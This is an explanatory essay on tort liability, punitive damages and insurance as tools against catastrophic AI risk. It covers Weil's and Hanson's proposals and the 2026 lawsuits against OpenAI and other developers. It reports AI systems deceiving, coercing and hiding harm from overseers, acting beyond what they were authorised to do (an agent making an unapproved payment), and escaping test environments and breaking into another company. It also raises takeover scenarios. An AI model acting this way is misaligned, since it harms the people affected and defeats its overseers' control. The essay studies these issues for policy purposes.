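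Gabriel Weil, who teaches at Touro Law, has a plan for both problems. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) sets it out for American law. Its three main parts are strict liability, compulsory insurance whose required coverage rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for catastrophes that a developer risked but didn't cause. Weil defended all three in a later talk, which the Berkman Klein Center describes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

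### What a victim has to prove

Somebody injured by an AI system would usually sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that this is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Courts also consider only a narrow range of precautions. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a court is unlikely to find a developer negligent simply for deciding to train a model. Negligence law may therefore make a developer more careful during a race, but it has little effect on whether the developer races at all.

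Product liability is little better, because a victim who blames a product's design generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, even though lawyers call this liability strict. It also applies only to things a company sells, so it probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model like the prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Strict liability in the full sense doesn't depend on carelessness. If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, or rubble from his dynamite hits you, he pays however careful he was. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this rule applies only to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. He wants courts to include the training and deployment of AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals among these activities. A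 developer would then have to weigh the whole risk of a project against its benefits, and one way to avoid paying damages would be to wait.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. In its case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also says developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model.

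### Damages in the two-developer example

Suppose each developer in the earlier two-developer example would lose only 100 in a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a court charges damages L after a catastrophe to whichever developer was racing, split equally if both were. Racing alone carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, so liability adds 0.1L to its expected cost. If both race, the chance is 12% and each pays half, so liability adds 0.06L to each developer's expected cost.

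| Damages, L | Racing while the other pauses (pausing gives 40) | Racing while the other races (pausing gives −10) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 500 | 30 | 2 | Assurance game |
| 1,000 | −20 | −28 | Pausing is always better |
| 1,000, but each developer can pay only 300 | 50 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The dilemma ends once L passes 400, but between 400 and 700 a developer will pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. That probability has to be at least about 55% at L = 500, and about 23% at L = 600. Above 700, neither developer wants to race even if the other does.

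Above 700 the two companies don't have to promise each other anything, and neither needs to inspect the other or ask for an antitrust waiver. Each stops because of what it would owe itself. (The rival does have to be within reach of the courts for both to stop.)

The last row of the table shows the weakness of liability. A company that can't pay what a court would award is judgment-proof, and it ignores any damages beyond its means. Raising L from 1,000 to a million would change nothing for a developer that owns 300. Liability would end the dilemma only if the developer could pay more than 400.

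### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Real developers would be in that position for the largest risks. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would create a liability of about $10 trillion. If humans went extinct, there would be no plaintiffs or courts.

Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, after near misses. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have gone much worse, the victims would recover their own losses (compensatory damages), and the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer had risked.

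In the interview, he gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the second to 8,000, given a population of about 8 billion. At $10 million per death, the 8,100 expected deaths come to $81 billion. If the developer could expect ten near misses, punitive damages would have to be $8.1 billion for each. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, which some people would consider most of the loss.

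Weil understands that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, so whether a developer could insure against a single award depends on the number of near misses. With ten, each award would be $8.1 billion, which a developer could just about insure against. With five, each would be $16.2 billion, and with one it would be the full $81 billion.

Frequent, smaller awards can also make liability work in the fourth row of the table, where the developer has only 300. If near misses are five times as likely as catastrophes, a court could charge 200 for each near miss instead of 1,000 for a catastrophe. The expected cost of racing would be the same as at L = 1,000, and the developer could pay any single award.

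### How to divide the bill

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, works through a smaller case. A company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, and each participant would receive a $20 million share of that on top of the $100,000.

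Not every injury deserves an equal share, because some say more about the larger danger than others. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, $2 billion in the clinical trial.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
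- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
- EP measures how far preventing this plaintiff's kind of injury would also prevent the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries that the developer could compensate.

Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients and gave the other 50 a wrong dose through an ordinary mistake. If EP is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would get about $33 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is for the deception, which is the behaviour that could one day lead to a catastrophe.

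Critics worry that a developer would prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The formula partly prevents this. If the developer prevented half of the original 100 injuries but a catastrophe remained just as likely, CT would fall by half, and the remaining 50 patients would each get $40 million in punitive damages instead of $20 million. The developer would save $5 million in compensation and nothing in punitive damages. But Weil acknowledges that if the developer prevented every injury, there would be no lawsuit, and it would owe nothing for a catastrophic risk as large as before.

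A related difficulty is how the formula counts harm. Suppose the clinical-trial system had only a 10% chance of hurting anyone. If the jury spreads $2 billion over the injuries that did happen, the developer's expected bill before deployment is $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. To charge the full amount, the court would have to award $20 billion. Weil defines CT as expected harm, which would give the larger figure, but then suggests that estimating it mostly means adding up the actual damage. The definition and this method agree only if a near miss was almost certain.

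### If no near miss comes

Weil's own biggest reservation, in *The limits of liability* (2024), is that the scheme fails for dangers that are unlikely to produce a near miss, because the developer would then expect to pay for neither the small harm nor the large one. For example, a highly capable system might behave well until it could take control, or it might do serious harm without leaving a trace.

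He thinks near misses will usually come first, for two reasons. Some systems will have narrow or short-term goals and no reason to avoid being caught, like the system whose only goal was to get its clinical trial finished. Others will try something ambitious and fail. The Hugging Face break-in fits the second description fairly well.

One such incident shows that near misses happen with today's models, but it is much weaker evidence about models that are better at hiding, which account for most of the feared harm. The solvency problem also returns when near misses are rare, because each award then has to be larger. If the expected number of near misses were 0.1, the award for the $81 billion risk would have to be $810 billion.

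Weil points out that a developer only has to expect near misses for the rule to work. In the best case, the developer would be worried enough about punitive damages to prevent both the near misses and the catastrophe, and no court would ever award such damages.

### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. In the interview's illustration, that decision would raise the damages from $81 billion to $801 billion. Juries already put a dollar value on pain and suffering, but they can draw on their own experience of pain, and they have no similar experience to help them estimate the chance of extinction.

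Weil would give jurors expert testimony and test results. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system could cause it and the chance that it would if it could. If both were 1% and the catastrophe would kill a million people, that route alone would add $1 billion to N. The accuracy of these estimates would depend on the quality of the tests. The jury would have to rely on what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision, not on hindsight.

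Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk needs some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury at least gets to see how the system failed. A regulator writing rules in advance has to guess both how large the danger is and what to do about it. Weil also thinks random errors in jury awards are tolerable if juries aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the average award it expects.

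That last argument holds only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $16.2 billion, for a correct average of $8.1 billion. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion then expects to pay only $5 billion, so liability is too weak even though juries are right on average.

Jurors may also go wrong on much easier questions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in ordinary AI accidents, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% blamed the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, those people moved some of its blame to the user or the victim, instead of the company that deployed it, in 27% to 73% of the cases, depending on how the researchers measured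 it.

Under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. If the victim in a near-miss case lost for that reason, there would be no punitive damages either. The experiment didn't ask anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so it doesn't show how badly juries would do at Weil's harder task.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, who works on insurance for AI, doubts that the scheme would improve safety much even if courts adopted it. Trout expects courts' estimates of the risk to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and thinks it may be hard to find small harms that reliably accompany large ones. A developer facing such unpredictable estimates might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. This seems a serious objection to relying on the courts alone, though less so if a legislature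 settled in advance how to estimate the risk.

### Limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that followed good industry practice and still created a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would probably have shown neither. Courts also have no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy it. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A limit of nine to one would reduce them from $2 billion to $90 million, less than a twentieth of the risk. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but a reform that depended on exceptions would give developers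 little certainty.

Polinsky and Shavell, who study law through economics, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in 10,000 sues, ordinary compensation deters almost nothing, whether or not anyone was malicious. Courts haven't adopted the idea, and Weil doesn't expect to persuade them. Many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, which is hard to justify when a company took every reasonable precaution.

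### Who could pay, and who would insure them

How judgment-proof developers are depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and asks which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. On their 2025 finances, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to find new investors or go bankrupt, although both have grown since and Anthropic has listed its shares. Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, but now thinks other distortions, such as the race for customers and overconfident founders, matter more.

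That revision applies to disasters costing about $20 billion. Weil's $81 billion is about four times as much, and it is only the expected cost of the risk, so the disaster itself would cost more. Even Alphabet could not pay damages of $10 trillion, the cost of a million deaths.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for companies that can't pay the damages they would owe. The developer still has no more to lose in a disaster, but it pays for the risk in advance through premiums, and the insurer can charge less if the developer is careful. Trout cites studies of environmental accidents which found strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care and that requiring insurance can help.

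Under Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm that a model could do and require enough insurance to cover it. A developer could deploy the model once it had bought that insurance or raised enough capital to go without it. Weil would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of insurance, ordinary compensation would apply to harm up to that amount, and punitive damages only to harm beyond it.

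Insurance could also help with developers who sincerely underrate the danger. Suppose one developer in the example believes that racing alone carries a 2% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%. Even at L = 1,000, and with enough money to pay, it expects 76 from racing and 40 from pausing, so it races. If it has to buy cover from an insurer that puts the chance at 10%, the premium is at least 100, and the developer expects −4 from racing even if it still believes the chance is 2%.

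If no insurer would sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a pause. One reader of Robin Hanson's earlier liability proposal at first saw it as a nearly total ban on human-level AI, but later decided it was better than any likely pause. The reader's own post, also called *Foom Liability*, recommends that the most ambitious developers carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. Commercial cover ends at around $20 billion, so the upper part of that range would stop any developer that couldn't raise the capital itself. Work would resume when an insurer or investors judged the risk acceptable, which is at least a clearer condition than the "broad scientific consensus" in the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

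Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that requiring companies to carry insurance probably won't make them pay for the harm they cause unless they are also liable for it. But Geistfeld (2026) warns, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, that strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

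### What courts could do and what needs a statute

| Change | Courts | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for dangerous AI | Could extend the rule on abnormally dangerous activities | Could order it and define which models it covers |
| A broad view of which harms were foreseeable | Could adopt it case by case | Not needed |
| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | State courts could allow them, but probably won't | The likelier route |
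| Damages for the value of a life to the person who died | Unlikely | Would have to change the wrongful-death statutes |
| Compulsory insurance | Can't require it | Needed |
| A share of punitive damages for AI safety research | Not a realistic route | Needed |

A defendant generally isn't liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Developers openly predict that misaligned AI could hurt people, but hardly anyone could predict exactly how. A victim's chances of winning would therefore depend on how broadly the court defined the harm that had to be foreseeable.

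In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for the dead person's own loss of life. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since no relatives would be left to sue. Weil doubts that judges who accepted the rest of his argument would go that far, but the rule would also undervalue deaths in smaller disasters.

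A statute can also set the rule before an accident happens. Courts can announce a rule only when they decide a case, and if AI develops quickly, the first case might end too late to influence developers. A statute would warn developers about punitive damages, and that warning might answer part of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness.

According to Weil, legislatures have almost never made it easier to sue, and most of what politicians call tort reform limits liability. OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophic AI harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Weil hopes his plan will look moderate if public alarm ever puts a ban or a pause on the agenda.

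### Hanson's checklist

Weil's proposal resembles an earlier one by Robin Hanson, an economist who is less worried than many about sudden AI disasters. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger was high and cost little if it was low. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control.) He too relies on strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages in near misses, but his formula doesn't ask a jury for the probability of anything:

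Damages = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with F above 1. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people on purpose.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
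- It stole other people's property.

With M and H both at $10 million and F at 3, an accident that met three conditions would cost $540 million, and one that met all eight would cost about $131 billion. A developer could work out in advance how much it might owe, which it can't do under Weil's formula.

Weil objects that the conditions are not yes-or-no questions and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first point. The agents clearly acted on their own and used stolen credentials, but lawyers could argue for months about whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent, and at F = 3 the answer would triple what OpenAI owed. The negligence condition also requires the inquiry into carelessness that strict liability is meant to avoid. Still, a legislature might reasonably prefer a crude formula that juries can apply. Weil would welcome a simpler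 version of his own formula if someone could design one that tracked the risk.

Hanson reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, could see the rule "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson later suggested paying part of the damages to a broader group than the victims, and Weil would similarly send a share to a safety fund. Either arrangement would avoid giving a patient $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

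### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes an alternative based on the liability rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, as in Weil's plan, but capped at a fixed maximum. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from the businesses using its model. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

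Exclusive liability and the liability cap are both meant to keep the risk insurable. Exclusive liability reduces litigation and saves insurers from paying for one accident through several policies. Without a cap, premiums could be prohibitive. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for American nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry could get. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the European equivalent under the Paris Convention, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. The article also warns that insurers and developers could argue over what counts as an "AI incident".

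In the two-developer example, a cap on liability has the same effect as insolvency. A cap of 300 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, and one above 400 ends it. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion wouldn't make developers any more careful and would only make them do less. That is a reason against setting the cap that high if the goal is to protect innovation, but someone who wants a moratorium would want developers to do less.

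The best argument for the nuclear model is that insurers monitor safety between accidents. American nuclear insurers pool their capacity, so they don't compete, and they send engineers to inspect the plants. To belong to the industry's insurance mutual, operators must also join its safety institute. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the board and the regulator its warnings, which the utility had ignored. Trout now recommends steering the major AI developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, that would cover only catastrophic risks.

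Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A liability cap leaves the public to bear the most extreme losses, which he most wants developers to worry about.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents another way to cover losses too large for one company to pay, by making the other developers pay part of them. Each developer would then have a reason to share safety techniques and monitor careless rivals. But a developer that had paused could have to pay for a disaster it tried to avoid. In the example with L = 1,000, if each developer can pay only 300, the rule would lower the value of pausing alone from −10 to −40, while joining the race would still be worth −4. The rule would have to exempt developers that had paused, or it would push them back into the race.

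For risks that no insurer or group of companies could cover, Trout proposes a government programme. Every developer above a size threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous surveyed experts judged the run to be. The experts would be rewarded for honest answers, and the fees would help fund safety research. If the fee for racing alone were 100, the developer in the example would get −20, the same as at L = 1,000, and a company with 300 could afford the fee.

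The fee is due before training starts, so it doesn't depend on near misses, juries or a surviving plaintiff. But setting it requires measuring a model's danger in advance, and experts disagree widely about such dangers. Weil makes a similar objection to taxing AI risk in general. He says that if officials could measure the risk that well, they could simply decide which models to allow.

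## What courts, regulators and insurers are doing now

People who sue AI developers rely mostly on laws much older than AI, and most of their suits are about finished products. Since the Hugging Face break-in, several plaintiffs have also asked judges to restrict how companies develop new models. The visible results so far are settlements and safer chatbots for teenagers. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were voluntary.

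| Action | Conduct it targets | What it would mean for frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits over chatbots, since 2024 | Chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, delusions or violence | Usually nothing |
| Florida v. OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | Presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children | Little, as Florida mainly wants changes to ChatGPT |
| Eight states v. OpenAI, 14 October | The same, plus agents that broke into other systems | Possible limits on self-improving models |
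| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 October | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Nothing yet |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers, 12 November | Building and deploying frontier models | A halt |
| California v. OpenAI, 16 November | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Conditions on testing, or an end to some of it |

### Injuries from chatbots

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and British Columbia had sued it over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

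Plaintiffs in these cases usually combine several claims:

- **Negligence:** the company tested the chatbot carelessly, for instance.
- **Defective design:** the chatbot should have ended a conversation about suicide, for instance, and referred the user to a crisis line.
- **Failure to warn:** the company knew or should have known about a danger and didn't tell users or their parents.
- **Consumer protection:** the company misled people about how safe the product was.

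For the first three, the victim also has to prove that the company's failure caused the injury. A chatbot company can argue that the user was already in crisis, or that someone else committed the crime. OpenAI blamed Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's deliberate act led directly to the harm, unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

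Agents that act on their own make causation even harder to establish. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the search for a slot but not the payment, and the developer couldn't have predicted that particular deal. Yao proposes that courts read the agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorised.

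Responsibility is easier to assign in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI gave the agents their task, ran them on its own computers and had no customer to share the blame.

Defective-design claims face another obstacle, because courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service. Developers also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling that binds other courts.

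The suits seem to have changed products. Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025. OpenAI added parental controls shortly after the Raine suit and introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. But a company can make these changes without delaying its next training run. Damages are also unlikely to slow a frontier developer. A hundred awards of $10 million would total $1 billion, which a company that spends tens of billions on chips could absorb.

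### Why states use consumer-protection law

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

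The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman as a defendant. Personal liability could influence a developer's choices more than a fine on the company, because it falls on the person who decides. But Florida's claims are about ChatGPT's safety, so losing the case would give Altman a reason to be careful about what OpenAI sells and says, and much less reason to slow its research.

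The eight states that sued on 14 October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They sued under consumer-protection law, which largely avoids the problem of causation because a state generally has to prove that a business practice was deceptive or unfair, without connecting it to a particular person's injury. The cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product.

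This approach has worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every state for up to $18 billion and to add stronger protections for children (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

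Penalties can grow very large because courts may count many violations. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a court treated 100,000 users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Because the maximum depends on how many people heard a false claim, it could be far larger for a fairly harmless product than for a secret project that endangered everyone.

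The eight states also complain about OpenAI's rogue agents, and Idaho blames the company for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want judges to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. No one has a reliable way to show that, so such an order could stop part of OpenAI's research indefinitely.

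A judge is more likely to order changes to ChatGPT than to restrict research. A company can stop deceiving consumers by making its models safer or by admitting that they are dangerous, as several chief executives already do in public. To justify restricting research that consumers never see, the states would need to win on unfairness or another theory. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT for Teens, since the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The states doubt that the current version is any safer.

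### Subpoenas and what they can uncover

The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day the eight states sued. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

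The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. If it finds a violation, it often settles the case with a 20-year order requiring regular outside assessments. Such an order could let the government monitor how a developer secures its research for years, even if it didn't limit the speed of development. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

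New York leads a group of 42 states investigating OpenAI's product safety and privacy. In August, the Alabama Attorney General announced that the state had subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face break-in (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Investigators can't always get the records they request. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages. If the state's suit survives OpenAI's first objections, a judge can enforce requests for more records. Access to those records may be the suit's most useful effect for anyone designing a pause, since outsiders know little about how often developers lose control of their models.

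### Suits aimed at unfinished models

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, asked OpenAI in a non-binding letter to stop all the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

California has sued OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. It alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes the safeguards of its public models during training and experiments, and that the company missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

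One of California's claims is public nuisance, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with the public's health, safety or use of property, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The state doesn't have to show a product, a sale or an injured customer, so nuisance can reach an unreleased prototype that product liability probably can't. The state can also ask for abatement, an order to remove the danger. The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

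To get an order about future testing, California has to show that the danger continues. The 80 incidents are evidence that it does, as is the fact that OpenAI's agents escaped again after it had expanded its monitoring. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. That is a poor defence to a nuisance claim, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by saying that other factories pollute too. But the objection does matter for the remedy, because an order that slowed OpenAI alone would be unilateral restraint imposed by a court, and Anthropic and Google could use the time to get ahead.

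On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

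If the nonprofits won, a single judge would require all five companies to stop, which the companies can't safely agree to do among themselves. Each would know that the other four had the same duty, and none would need an antitrust waiver to obey. A settlement would be riskier, because if all five promised the nonprofits that they would slow down, the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* could call it another agreement to hold back products. Chinese developers would be free to continue either way.

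The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. They must also persuade a judge that building superintelligence is already illegal, though no legislature has banned it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about suits that try to stop a disaster before it happens.

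An unusual amount of the evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Amodei putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes smaller incidents at several developers, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Executives' warnings about AI now provide evidence both for people who want a halt and, in *Buist*, for people who object to a slowdown, so the executives' lawyers may advise them to say less.

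### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Nearly all the American suits rest on state law, so the most important federal question is how much of that law Congress might override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the freeze tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

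Congress could write a future override that displaces only statutes written for AI, such as California's disclosure law, and leaves nuisance, negligence and consumer protection law in place. A broader override could end most of the suits described here. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill that Congress has yet to pass. Democrats take control of both houses in January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

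| Measure | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence by itself | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Would shield developers that publish technical details when professionals, such as doctors, use their AI and make mistakes | Introduced in 2025 |
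| Illinois bill backed by OpenAI | Would limit liability for catastrophic harm | Proposed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes software a product and eases proof | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have eased claims based on fault | Withdrawn |

AB 316 removes one legal defense, but Yao points out that it doesn't settle how the user and the developer should divide responsibility. The Illinois bill matters more for a catastrophe, because it would reduce the damages owed when the harm is greatest.

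Some scholars would prefer no new statutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules on fraud, injury and contracts adapt well to new technology, whereas special rules go out of date and give large companies a chance to shape them. The argument fits the chatbot cases, where courts are applying familiar rules to familiar kinds of harm. California's suit, which uses a nuisance law from 1872 against AI agents, also supports it. The argument is less convincing for disasters that nobody survives or can pay for, because the first case would come too late.

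The EU has gone furthest in widening liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that the victim has shown to be likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence. The directive also removes the option countries had to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items.

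Even so, the directive would do little about a race inside the laboratories. It applies only to products that companies put on the market, and only individuals can claim compensation. If OpenAI's prototype had broken into a French company instead of Hugging Face, that company couldn't have claimed under the directive.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped more. It covered claims based on fault. A victim who proved that a developer had broken a relevant duty could have asked the court to presume that the breach had caused the AI's harmful behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an escaped model therefore still depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

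### What insurers cover

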